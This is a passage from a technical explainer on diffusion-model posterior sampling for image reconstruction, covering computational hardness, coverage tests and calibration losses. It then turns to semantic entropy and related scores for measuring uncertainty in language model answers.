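where $C$ is the variance of the denoising distribution. If random noise carries the sample further towards −1, $C$ shrinks and so does the correction. At $m = -0.99$ the shift is about 0.66, when it should be 1.99. The prior score then takes over and completes an image without a lesion. About 16% of runs end this way if the steps are very small.

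A radiologist who saw the lesion in only eight or nine of ten restorations might mistake variation caused by the sampler for real uncertainty. In this example, DPS with the factor $1/\sigma^2$ almost never loses the lesion, because its pull, though too strong, happens to be in the right direction. The method that was exact for the single pixel with a Gaussian prior is therefore the worse one here.

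Real medical priors plausibly have many modes, since patients differ in anatomy and disease. Tests on single numbers show that the problem can occur even when the scanner is linear and the measurement is nearly conclusive, but they can't show how often or how badly it affects real scans.

### Why no fast method works for every distribution

Gupta, Jalal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* that, if one-way functions exist, no algorithm can sample quickly and accurately from the posterior for every prior that a diffusion model can represent. Improving the approximation is therefore not always a practical remedy.

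A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to invert. Finding an input that gives a known output takes more than polynomial time, so as the input gets longer, the time eventually exceeds every fixed power of its length. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but their existence is the most basic assumption in cryptography.

The proof starts from an artificial image with two parts, a random string $s$ and $f(s)$, where $f$ is a one-way function. Such images are easy to produce by choosing $s$ and then computing $f(s)$. But if the scanner records only $f(s)$, a posterior sampler must find an $s$ that matches it, which means inverting $f$.

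This example matters only if a reasonable network can compute its scores, so Gupta and colleagues encode each bit of $f(s)$ by restricting pixel values to one of two fine grids, offset from each other by half a step. Heavy noise blurs both grids into the same bell curve, so the score no longer depends on $f(s)$. With light noise, the network can read $s$ from the first part of the image and compute $f(s)$. A network of polynomial size can therefore approximate the score at every noise level, and a diffusion model can generate the images quickly when there is no measurement to match.

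Sampling remains hard even if the sampler may miss by a small distance and fail on a tenth of measurements. This result also applies to particle methods, which run many weighted samples, called particles, in parallel and approach the correct distribution as the number of particles grows. In the worst case, these methods need more than a polynomial number of particles.

Rejection sampling works but is slow. It draws an image from the prior, keeps it with probability $e^{-\lVert Ax - y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, and repeats until it keeps one. Its running time grows exponentially with the number of measurements. For example, if a random image matches one measurement with probability 1/10, it matches 20 independent measurements with probability $10^{-20}$. Gupta and colleagues show that this running time is close to the best possible in general, under the stronger assumption that some one-way functions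 take exponential time to invert.

### Does the hardness result still stand?

In October 2026 AI systems refuted a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables can be satisfied, takes time exponential in $n$. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes an algorithm from OpenAI that takes less time than this. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another.

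The main theorem of Gupta and colleagues still holds, because it requires only that inversion take more than polynomial time. One-way functions may still exist, since the new algorithms take far more than polynomial time. Fortnow also notes that OpenAI's algorithm does not carry over to all problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

The claim that rejection sampling is nearly optimal now has less support. Suppose that each output bit of $f$ depends on at most $k$ input bits, for some fixed $k$. Inverting $f$ is then a $k$-SAT problem in the input bits, and OpenAI's algorithm solves such problems in less than exponential time, so these functions can no longer satisfy the stronger assumption. More complicated functions still might, because translating them into 3-SAT can add so many variables that the new algorithm gives no advantage.

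None of this makes image samplers faster in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input that would fit in a computer's memory.

### Samplers with guarantees

Hospital scans do not contain cryptographic puzzles, so the theorem does not rule out fast, accurate samplers for realistic images. Gupta and colleagues conclude that any guarantee that a sampler is both fast and accurate must rest on assumptions about the data.

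Chang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion*, offer a guarantee for a method they first released in December 2025. It does not replace the denoising distribution with a point or a Gaussian. It starts from another exact expression for the posterior score:

$$\nabla \log p_t(x_t \mid y) = \frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;\mathbb{E}[x_0 \mid x_t, y] - x_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

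The only unknown is the average clean image given both the noisy image and the measurement. Chang and colleagues estimate it by averaging clean images drawn with Langevin dynamics, which repeatedly moves an image a small step along a score and adds fresh noise. The score for this inner procedure can be computed from the learned prior score, the known likelihood of a clean image and the known formula for adding noise. A separate Langevin run provides the starting images (a warm start).

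For the squared signal, this approach would average over both −0.7 and 1.3 instead of squaring their mean. It takes more computation than DPS because it runs Langevin dynamics inside the diffusion process.

Chang and colleagues bound the error in Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance the samples would have to move to match the true posterior. For any pixel, the standard deviation of the samples differs from that of the posterior by at most this distance. The bound limits errors in rare possibilities less tightly. Losing a mode that has a probability of 1% and lies 10 units from the rest adds only about 1 unit to the distance.

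The bound holds for posteriors with several modes, where guarantees for older sampling methods usually fail. It doesn't contradict the hardness theorem, because it depends on the accuracy of the learned prior score and on a measure of how badly the prior and the likelihood conflict. If one-way functions exist, the method must either run slowly or lose accuracy on the distributions that Gupta and colleagues constructed.

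## Testing the spread of image samples against the truth

The guarantee by Chang and colleagues depends on the accuracy of the learned prior score, which nobody knows for real images. Engineers therefore have to test samplers on images for which they know the truth.

### The replication test

A tester can measure coverage by repeating one experiment many times:

1. Pick a true image at random from a test set.
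2. Simulate its measurement, including the noise.
3. Run the sampler on that measurement many times.
4. Use the samples to form a region that should contain the truth with 90% probability.
5. Check whether the true image lies inside the region.

If the prior is right and the sampler is exact, the true image lies inside the 90% credible region in 90% of repetitions. With 2,500 repetitions, chance typically shifts the measured coverage by about 0.6 percentage points.

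The region in step 4 is usually defined for the whole image at once. A simple choice is a ball centered on the average of the samples. The tester measures how far each sample lies from that average (the root of the summed squared pixel differences) and picks the radius that contains 90% of the samples. The true image is covered if its distance from the average is no greater than that radius.

The choice of true images determines which errors the test can detect. With photographs, a wrong prior and an inexact sampler both distort the coverage. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) isolates the effect of the sampler. A calorimeter records the energy of particles on a grid, here of 24 by 64 cells, and some cells may be dead. Raj and Esha generate 1,000 true images with a diffusion model, blank out a block of 8 by 8 cells, and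 have four samplers fill the gap 50 times each, using the same diffusion model as the prior. As in the rank test of Talts and colleagues, the true images come from the model's own prior, so any miscalibration must come from the sampler or from numerical error.

### Five methods on blurred photographs

Thong and colleagues ran the replication test on 96-by-96-pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. They blurred each photograph by averaging blocks of 3 by 3 pixels and added a little noise. They then tested five restoration methods, with 2,500 repetitions each, which took about 1,100 hours on graphics processors.

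The two oldest approaches use simple hand-written priors. One is a Gaussian model of smooth images, and the other is total variation, which favours images made of flat patches. Two newer methods learn their priors from photographs and draw samples with Langevin dynamics. The fifth, DDRM, is a diffusion method from 2022.

| Method | Accuracy (dB) | Coverage at 80% target | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
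| Gaussian model | 30.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Total variation | 31.7 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Langevin, learned convex prior | 32.0 | 91.2% | 91.7% | 94.1% |
| Langevin, denoising network as prior | 33.0 | 89.6% | 90.7% | 93.1% |
| DDRM | 43.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

DDRM was by far the most accurate method, but its 90% regions never contained the true image. The decibel figures aren't strictly comparable, because methods designed for single-channel images ran on greyscale copies and the others ran on colour photographs. Even so, choosing a method by accuracy would have meant picking one with almost no coverage. Thong and colleagues consider total variation more reliable than DDRM for judging uncertainty, because total variation's regions, though too large, do contain the true image.

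The Langevin methods look well calibrated at the 90% target, but their coverage hardly changes with the target. With the convex prior, the method's regions contained the true image in 91.2% of cases at the 80% target and in only 95.0% at the 99.9% target. This suggests that its samples were too spread out for most images and too concentrated for a few, and that the two errors balanced near the 90% target.

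### How strict is a region for the whole image?

A region that covers thousands of pixels together can miss the true image even when the samples' spread is only slightly too narrow, so DDRM's coverage of 0% does not show that its samples were nearly identical. Suppose an image has 9,216 pixels with independent errors, and the samples are centred correctly but their spread is 5% too narrow. Separate 90% intervals for each pixel still contain the true value 88% of the time.

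The true image almost always lies outside the ball. Its squared distance is about 11% larger than a typical sample's, while a squared distance summed over 9,216 independent pixels varies by only about 1.5% from one draw to the next. The effect is weaker in real images, where the errors of neighbouring pixels are correlated. DDRM's 0% therefore shows that its samples do not follow the posterior, but not how much too narrow they are.

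The same arithmetic helps explain the flat coverage of the Langevin methods. With 9,216 independent pixels, the radius of the 99.9% ball is less than 2% larger than that of the 80% ball. If the spread is wrong for a given image, the truth tends to fall inside both balls or outside both.

If the goal is to measure the brightness of one spot, the test should check intervals for that spot. Some questions, such as whether two marks belong to the same lesion, depend on the joint behaviour of many pixels and require testing the samples as whole images.

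### A benchmark with known posteriors

With photographs, we cannot tell whether the error comes from the prior or the sampler. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (Zach, Haouchat and Unser, 2025) avoids this problem by using artificial signals whose prior is known exactly. Each signal is a sequence of 64 numbers, built by adding up random jumps. The jumps come from one of six distributions, including a bell curve, distributions that sometimes produce very large jumps, and one in which many jumps are exactly zero.

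Gibbs sampling can draw efficiently from the correct posterior for these signals. It adds auxiliary variables and then updates one group of variables at a time, drawing each group from its exact distribution given the rest. Zach and colleagues took 200,000 draws for each measurement after discarding the first 100,000.

They compared these reference samples with the output of three diffusion samplers: DPS; DiffPIR, a related method; and DPnP, which alternates between denoising a sample and pulling it towards the measurement. The tasks were to remove noise, undo blur, fill in missing entries and reconstruct a signal from some of its frequencies, as in a fast MRI scan. They used 1,000 test signals for each distribution of jumps and drew 50 samples per measurement from each sampler.

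The Gibbs samples had coverages between 86% and 92%, against a target of 90%. For most distributions of jumps, DPS and DiffPIR had coverages at or near 0%. DPnP usually did better but still fell well short of the target.

Zach and colleagues then replaced the neural network with an ideal denoiser, which uses Gibbs sampling at every diffusion step. Coverage stayed near 0% in most cases for DPS and DiffPIR, and ranged from 6% to 67% for DPnP. A better-trained network would therefore not have solved the problem. The remaining errors come mainly from how the samplers incorporate the measurement.

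In other cases the coverage was 100%, which can be worse than 0% and doesn't necessarily mean that the sampler was just cautious. Zach and colleagues count a true signal as covered if its posterior density is at least as high as that of the sample ranked at the 90% mark, so every true signal passes if all the samples are very improbable. For example, a sampler that always returned the same extremely large numbers would have a coverage of 100%. DPS and DiffPIR reached 100% on all four tasks when many of the true jumps were exactly zero. A likely reason is that their samples contained small jumps where the true signals were flat, which made the samples very improbable.

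### Two reservations about the near-zero coverages

Zach and colleagues chose each sampler's settings to minimise the squared error of the average of ten samples. This criterion favours samples that are too similar. If the posterior variance is $V$, the average of $K$ exact samples has an expected squared error of

$$V\left(1 + \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

With ten samples, this is $1.1V$. A sampler that returned the posterior mean every time would have an error of only $V$, so the tuning would select it over an exact sampler. The results therefore describe the samplers when tuned for accuracy, as engineers often tune them. Other settings might give better coverage.

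Joint regions are a strict test here too, though less so than for photographs because the signals have only 64 entries. If the entries were independent and the spread 20% too narrow, intervals for single entries would contain the truth 81% of the time, but a joint region would contain it only 11% of the time. Some of DPnP's low coverages could come from errors of about this size. But if narrow spread were the only fault, the spread would have to be at least 30% too narrow for coverage to round to 0%. DPS and DiffPIR therefore have a substantial error even after allowing for the strict test.

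This problem did not show in the samples' accuracy. For signals whose jumps follow a bell curve, the average of the DPS samples had a squared error only about 3% above the best possible, even though the coverage was 0%.

### Why accuracy favours samples that are too similar

Accuracy is even more misleading when testers score individual restorations instead of their average. For a single sample $\hat{x}$ and a true image $x$,

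$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{x} - x \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{x})$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the sampler's distribution. For an exact sampler both terms on the right equal the posterior variance, so a single sample has twice the squared error of the posterior mean. On the decibel scale, it scores about 3 dB lower. A sampler can therefore gain up to 3 dB by suppressing all variety.

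Qiu and colleagues call this mismatch between accuracy and correct spread the "Accuracy Trap". In an artificial problem with 16 unknown numbers, they compared diffusion samplers with exact posterior samples. One sampler, RED-Diff, had a slightly lower error than the exact samples (1.11 against 1.13), although its samples matched the posterior badly.

Real scans have no exact posterior samples for comparison. Qiu and colleagues therefore propose the score-based kernel Stein discrepancy, or score-KSD, the measure behind the CT comparison at the start. It requires neither the true image nor samples from the true posterior. If $s(x)$ is the score of the posterior, then exact samples satisfy

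$$\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)^\top f(x) + \nabla \cdot f(x)\big] = 0$$

for every smooth function $f$ that does not grow too fast. For example, a standard bell curve has the score $s(x) = -x$. With $f(x) = x$, the expression is $1 - x^2$, which averages zero because the variance is 1. Samples with half the correct standard deviation would give an average of 0.75.

Score-KSD finds the largest violation over a family of functions $f$, using a formula that compares pairs of samples. It uses the diffusion model's estimate at very low noise levels for the prior's part of the posterior score.

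On inverse scattering, which reconstructs an object from the waves it deflects, the most accurate method reached 35.1 dB with a score-KSD of 5.0 (lower is better). MCG-Diff reached only 27.4 dB but had the lowest score-KSD, 1.9. DPS reached 31.4 dB with a score-KSD of 97. In MRI, however, RED-Diff was best on both measures, so an accurate method can also have good spread.

That result for RED-Diff calls for some caution, because in the artificial problem its score-KSD of 1.57 was far worse than the 0.35 of exact samples. The difference may come from the number of samples. The artificial problem had 500 samples of 16 numbers each, while the MRI test had 50 samples, each a whole image. The score is zero at the peak of the posterior, so samples clustered there can get a lower score-KSD than a small set of exact samples, whose large scores average out only slowly. The same doubt applies to the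 CT comparison, where RED-Diff also had the lower value.

Score-KSD has other limits. It needs the scanner's noise level, and its values are comparable only within one task. It assumes the learned prior is correct, so samples that reproduce a wrong prior can get good values. It can also miss samples that are split between peaks in the wrong proportions. If a posterior has two peaks far apart, the score near each peak is almost the same whether that peak has a probability of 50% or 98%. Score-KSD might therefore fail to detect a sampler that sent nearly all its runs to one of two equally likely answers, as DPS did with the squared signal.

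### Reference posteriors in physics

When simulation requires little enough computation, testers can build a reference posterior by brute force. Yao, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this for physics problems in *PosteriorBench*. They drew many candidates from the prior, simulated a measurement of each and discarded those that did not fit the recorded data. They typically kept 100 candidates and weighted them by likelihood.

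The benchmark has four tasks. Solvers must infer the permeability of porous ground from a few pressure readings, the source of a physical field from a few values of that field, the structure of rock around a carbon dioxide store from a few wells, and the make-up of a cloudy material from blurred optical images. Yao and colleagues tested eight solvers on all four. They compared the mean and standard deviation at every point with those of the reference, along with other properties of the samples, but did not measure coverage.

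The best solver for each task had a relative error of 6% to 14% in the mean and 20% to 41% in the standard deviation. Part of the error in the standard deviation comes from the reference, since 100 samples determine a standard deviation only to within about 7%. But in maps for the porous-ground and source tasks, two of the strongest diffusion solvers mostly underestimated the standard deviation.

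Judging a solver by its mean alone can be misleading. The solver MC dropout produces variety by randomly switching off parts of a neural network. On the cloudy material, its error in the mean was slightly smaller than that of FunDPS, a diffusion sampler for physical fields (15.5% against 16.1%). But its error in the standard deviation was 85%, against 29% for FunDPS, and its samples were visibly too smooth.

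Yao and colleagues also varied the guidance weight of FunDPS. The best weight generally rose as the measurement noise fell, as Bayes' rule predicts. At a given noise level, however, no single weight gave both the most accurate mean and the most accurate standard deviation. Stronger guidance often made the samples too similar.

Training the prior on a wider range of examples did not solve this either. When Yao and colleagues widened the range for the source task, the error of individual samples against one reference field fell from 42% to 30%, but the error in the standard deviation rose from 32% to 37%.

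### A case with good coverage

Diffusion samplers can also be well calibrated. In *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone*, Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026) applied one to the figures that European grid operators publish on power generation, consumption and cross-border flows. In each zone, generation plus imports should equal consumption plus exports, but the published figures often don't balance.

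Pirlet and colleagues simulated four electricity systems of 6 to 35 zones so that they would know the true values, then added random errors of 50 to 300 megawatts to every figure. They trained the diffusion model only on the noisy figures and made every sample satisfy the energy balance exactly. On the two smaller systems, 90% intervals contained the true values at least 88.6% of the time. On the larger systems, the intervals were too wide, so they contained the true values more often than they should.

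These results are better than those for blurred photographs partly because the problem depends less on the prior. The sampler received a noisy reading of every quantity, along with the size of the noise. The learned prior's spread was 77% too wide for individual quantities, but the readings corrected most of that error. A fast MRI scan has no readings for part of the image, so nothing would correct an error in the prior there. Real electricity data are also harder than the simulation, because reporting errors persist over time and differ systematically between operators.

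### Why samples from the prior can pass

As the two-pixel example showed, samples from the correct prior have the right coverage on average, even though they ignore the measurement. Replication tests that report only average coverage therefore need a further check.

Lemos and colleagues proposed a test in 2023 called Tests of Accuracy with Random Points, or TARP. As Remy and colleagues describe it, the tester chooses a reference image, draws a ball around it that just reaches the true image, and calculates the share of samples inside the ball. After many repetitions with new true images and measurements, these shares should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

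This is a version of the rank test that ranks images by their distance from the reference. It needs only samples, not a formula for their probability. Because the reference can lie anywhere, the test can also reveal errors that a test using balls around the average would miss.

The result depends on how the reference is chosen. Lemos and colleagues chose theirs at random, without regard to the measurement. Samples from the prior can pass that test because they come from the same distribution as the true images, so the distances of both from a fixed reference also follow the same distribution. If the tester instead uses a rough restoration of the measurement as the reference, the true image will usually be closer to it than samples from the prior are, so the ball will contain too few samples.

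Errors can still cancel when the references depend on the measurement. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally likely measurements, A and B. With one way of choosing references, the regions at the 50% level contain the truth 70% of the time for A and 30% for B. The average is 50%, so the test does not detect the error. A second way of choosing references gives 60% for A and 40% for B, which also averages 50%. But if the tester uses the first way for A and the second for B, the average is $(70 + 40)/2 = 55\%$, and the test detects the error.

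### Training a model for correct coverage

Remy and colleagues turned this idea into a training loss, TARP-CvM, named after the Cramér–von Mises statistic. A reference rule $\psi$ assigns a reference image to every measurement. If $F_\psi(\alpha)$ is the coverage at level $\alpha$ under that rule, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\psi \int_0^1 \big(F_\psi(\alpha) - \alpha\big)^2\, d\alpha$$

Each rule's coverage error is squared before averaging over rules. If one rule gives a coverage 10 points too high and another 10 points too low, both errors count, whereas pooling the two coverages would cancel them out.

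Remy and colleagues prove that the loss is zero only if the model equals the true posterior for almost every measurement. This result requires rules that can place references anywhere and switch from one way of choosing them to another across any flat boundary in the space of measurements. To meet these conditions, some of the rules start from a rough restoration of every measurement. Each splits the measurements into two groups at a random boundary and shifts the restorations in each group by a different random amount. Remy and colleagues also add simpler rules that they found helped training. Some use one image drawn from the prior as the reference for all measurements, and others use the model's own samples.

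Training also requires a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A sample is either inside a ball or outside it, so Remy and colleagues replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve. They also fix the random noise in advance, which lets them trace each parameter's effect through the sampling process.

They first tested the loss, TARP-CvM, on a problem with eight unknown numbers and a known posterior. It recovered the posterior, while a model trained only for correct average coverage ended up biased and too wide. They then applied the loss to diffusion models for inverse scattering, MRI and fluid flow. These models take the measurement as a direct input, so they do not need the approximations used by DPS. Even so, all three were strongly overconfident after ordinary training, and training them longer in the same way did not help.

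Remy and colleagues gave each model 24,000 further training steps with one of several additional losses. The main alternative to TARP-CvM was the energy score, which penalises samples for being far from the truth and rewards them for being far from one another. They also used Mira, a separate score based on other random regions, to avoid judging their method only by the quantity it optimises. Mira is 2/3 for a calibrated model and lower for an overconfident one.

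Before the additional training, the models had Mira scores between 0.51 and 0.61. TARP-CvM was the only loss that brought all three into the range expected of a calibrated model. In inverse scattering it reached 0.68, while the energy score reached 0.53. TARP-CvM widened the spread by 15% to 58%. The accuracy of the average restoration did not change in two of the tasks and fell by 0.8 dB in MRI. Single samples lost between 0.35 and 1.9 dB, as expected when a model stops suppressing variety.

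The improvement is less clear on the TARP coverage error, which is the average gap between the target and actual coverage. In inverse scattering, TARP-CvM had the lowest error, but at 0.28 it was still more than half the 0.5 that a model would get if its regions never contained the truth. Yet the same model's Mira score indicated that it was calibrated. In MRI, the energy score gave the lowest coverage error, but that model's Mira score indicated overconfidence. A good value on one of these measures is therefore weak evidence that the samples follow the posterior.

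The MRI model also failed when the sampler changed. Remy and colleagues trained with a 20-step sampler and tested the models with 100 and 500 steps, which should follow the learned distribution more closely. The scattering and fluid-flow models stayed calibrated according to Mira, but the MRI model became overconfident again, even more than the model trained without the calibration loss. The extra training had apparently compensated for the short sampler's errors without correcting the underlying score. Remy and colleagues therefore advise using the same number of steps in calibration and in practice, although the computation needed for training grows in proportion to that number.

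## Measuring disagreement among a language model's answers

Anyone who measures how much a language model's answers vary must first decide which differences between answers matter. Testers can compare two images pixel by pixel because brightness is a number, but text has no such scale.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives the example of a model that, when asked for the capital of France, answers "Paris" 50% of the time, "It's Paris" 40% of the time and "London" 10% of the time. If every wording counts as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.36 bits, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Adding the two Paris probabilities together before calculating the entropy lowers it to 0.47 bits.

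### The semantic entropy algorithm

Semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings. The best-known version comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, and has four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Test pairs of answers for entailment in both directions. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is.
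3. Group the answers into clusters. An answer joins a cluster if it and a member of that cluster entail each other, and otherwise starts a new one.
4. Estimate the probability $p_c$ of each cluster and compute the entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$.

The entailment test includes the question, because the word "Paris" entails nothing on its own. It runs in both directions because a specific answer entails a vaguer one but not the reverse. For example, "The service launched on 1 October 1998" entails "The service launched in 1998". This strict rule can separate answers that don't conflict. When Llama 2 gave a year in one answer and the full date in two others, the algorithm put the year and the full date in different clusters and flagged the question as unreliable.

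A second model judges whether the answers entail each other. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small classifier, and checked it against 300 answers they had labelled by hand. It was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. If ten answers all mean the same thing, a single mistake that splits one off raises the entropy from 0 to 0.47 bits.

If the model's token probabilities are available, the probability of a cluster comes from adding up those of its sampled answers and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. Otherwise it is simply the cluster's share of the samples, which gives discrete semantic entropy. For ten answers in clusters of 6, 3 and 1, this is

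$$-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 0.3\log_2 0.3 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 \approx 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

The minimum is 0, when all ten answers agree, and the maximum is 3.32 bits, when all ten differ in meaning.

### Simpler and graded scores

Majority agreement, or self-consistency, is the fraction of samples that give the most frequent answer. For ten samples in clusters of 6, 3 and 1, it is 0.6. It is also 0.6 for clusters of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, although the entropy is higher, at 1.77 bits, because majority agreement does not depend on whether the minority answers agree with one another. An even simpler score is the number of distinct meanings, which is three in the first case and five in the second.

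SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues introduced in 2023, is more useful for long responses because it shows which sentences are doubtful. The model writes one response and then several more, and the method checks each sentence of the first response for consistency with each of the others (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*). One part of *SelfCheck-Eval* uses a comparison that needs less computation, scoring a response by how common its words are across all the samples and pooling words with very similar meanings. An unusual name would noticeably affect the score, but an added "not" would barely change it.

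Other scores replace the yes-or-no clusters with degrees of similarity, so that "1998" is closer to "1 October 1998" than to "1975". Lin and colleagues treat the answers as a network in which the strength of the link between two answers is the average of the probabilities that each entails the other. They use the network's eigenvalues to calculate the number of meanings, which need not be a whole number. Two answers count as one meaning if their link is 1, as two if it is 0, and as 1.33 if it is 0.5.

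Kernel language entropy also starts from such a network. It smooths the links with a similarity kernel, so that two answers count as related if a third answer connects them, and then computes an entropy from the kernel's eigenvalues. Semantic nearest neighbour entropy adds up each answer's similarity to all the samples, giving the most weight to close matches, and needs no clusters or eigenvalues. According to McCabe and colleagues, these refinements add more settings to choose and make the scores harder to interpret.

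All the entropies and counts describe a question rather than a particular answer, so in the Gobbo example the semantic entropy is 1.16 bits whether the user receives "Shylock" or "Jessica". In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) therefore prefer scores that depend on the answer given to the user, such as dissimilarity, the average difference in meaning between that answer and the other samples. "Jessica" would get a much worse score than "Shylock".

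### The original evidence

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on four OPT language models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions each from TriviaQA and CoQA, where the CoQA questions are about a passage given to the model. They sampled ten answers per question and counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with a reference answer.

With the largest model, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. The number of distinct meanings had AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the model gave an average of 1.9 different meanings for questions it answered correctly and 3.9 for those it got wrong.

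Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 400 test questions from each of five datasets, which covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and simple mathematics. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-4 judged whether the answers were correct.

| Score | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
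|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

Farquhar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on short biographies of 21 little-known people. They had a model split each biography into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to those questions. Resampling whole biographies would not have worked, because one version might begin with the person's family and another with their career. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false. Discrete semantic entropy detected the false claims better than two methods that asked GPT-4 whether the claim was true.

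Farquhar and colleagues limit the method to what they call confabulations, wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for example, a model may name the correct protein variant in some runs and a wrong one in others. The method doesn't cover errors that a model repeats, such as misconceptions from its training data, or false statements that training has rewarded.

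Farquhar and colleagues call their figures a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the tests counted every kind of error. That is reasonable, but 0.79 is still the relevant figure for a user who wants to avoid wrong answers of any kind.

### Results on newer models

On newer models, semantic entropy still helps predict errors, but it no longer clearly outperforms simpler scores. Fadeeva and colleagues compared many uncertainty scores on three models, using six question sets and ten samples per question. They report the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a system discards the most uncertain ones. The ratio is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for a perfect ordering. In the table, "base" models have had only their initial training, and "instruct" models were also trained to follow instructions.

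| Model | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Dissimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.452 | 0.414 | 0.505 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.323 | 0.376 | 0.379 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.525 | 0.401 | 0.630 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.206 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.372 | 0.319 | 0.477 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.276 | 0.299 | 0.327 |

Perplexity needs only the token probabilities of a single answer. It outperformed semantic entropy on all three base models. It did worse on the instruct models, but the gap was clear only for Llama.

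*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a similar result for Gemma 2 9B, a 2024 model. In six of ten comparisons, the ordinary entropy of the model's predictions had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy from 16 samples. The largest gap was 0.866 against 0.535.

Results also vary greatly by type of question. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) covers several models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. In one of its comparisons, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.76 on TriviaQA but only 0.53, close to chance, on school mathematics problems. Semantic entropy calculated from token probabilities did worse on all eight question sets.

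*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared 24 methods of estimating uncertainty from a model's text output alone, using four models and four sets of questions. No method was best in every case. Methods that compare candidate answers generally did well, as did those that combine several signals, such as sampling and the model's stated confidence.

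It is unclear whether sampling is needed to detect uncertainty in very small models. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) tested models with about a billion parameters or fewer and found that token entropy was almost always near zero, even for wrong answers. Yet five samples from one model gave the options D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. These findings seem to conflict, because a model that is almost certain of every token should nearly always repeat the same answer. The two measurements may have used different settings. Mudgal also found that sending uncertain questions to a larger model raised accuracy by up to 50 percentage points. But the tests had only 20 to 50 questions each, and on one of them the system sent 80% of the questions to the larger model, which would raise accuracy even if the questions were chosen at random.

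### Errors from small samples

With only five or ten samples, chance can hide a model's uncertainty. A model that gives its main answer 80% of the time will give it all five times in about 33% of trials, since $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. A model that gives its main answer 99% of the time will do so in about 95% of trials. Five identical answers are therefore weak evidence of which model produced them. Ten identical answers are stronger evidence, but the 80% model still produces them in about 11% of trials.

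Discrete semantic entropy is too low on average when it is estimated from a small sample. If a model gives one answer 80% of the time and a single other answer 20% of the time, its true semantic entropy is 0.72 bits, but the estimate averages 0.55 bits with five samples and 0.64 with ten. The error is larger when the model has many rare answers, because most of them never appear in the sample.

McCabe and colleagues measured this bias on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets. Nobody knows a model's true semantic entropy, so they used an estimate from 100 samples as the reference. With ten samples, discrete semantic entropy was lower than this reference on average.

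Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If $f_1$ of the $n$ answers have a meaning that appears only once, the chance that the next answer will have a new meaning is roughly $f_1/n$. With $k$ meanings observed, the estimated total number is

$$\frac{kn}{n - f_1}$$

For clusters of 6, 3 and 1, this gives $3 \times 10/9$, or 3.33 meanings. The formula fails if every answer is different, so McCabe and colleagues use the larger of this estimate and the eigenvalue count of Lin and colleagues. They then shrink the observed shares to leave room for unseen meanings, and they give rare meanings extra weight. In this example, the entropy estimate rises from 1.30 to 1.53 bits if the clusters are clear-cut.

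The corrected estimate was closest to the reference for all 20 combinations of model and question set. On biomedical questions, the mean squared error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model. The correction can overshoot if a very rare meaning happens to appear among the first ten answers, because the formula then overestimates how many meanings are missing. The result also depends on the clusters, and a classifier that puts paraphrases in separate clusters raises the estimate.

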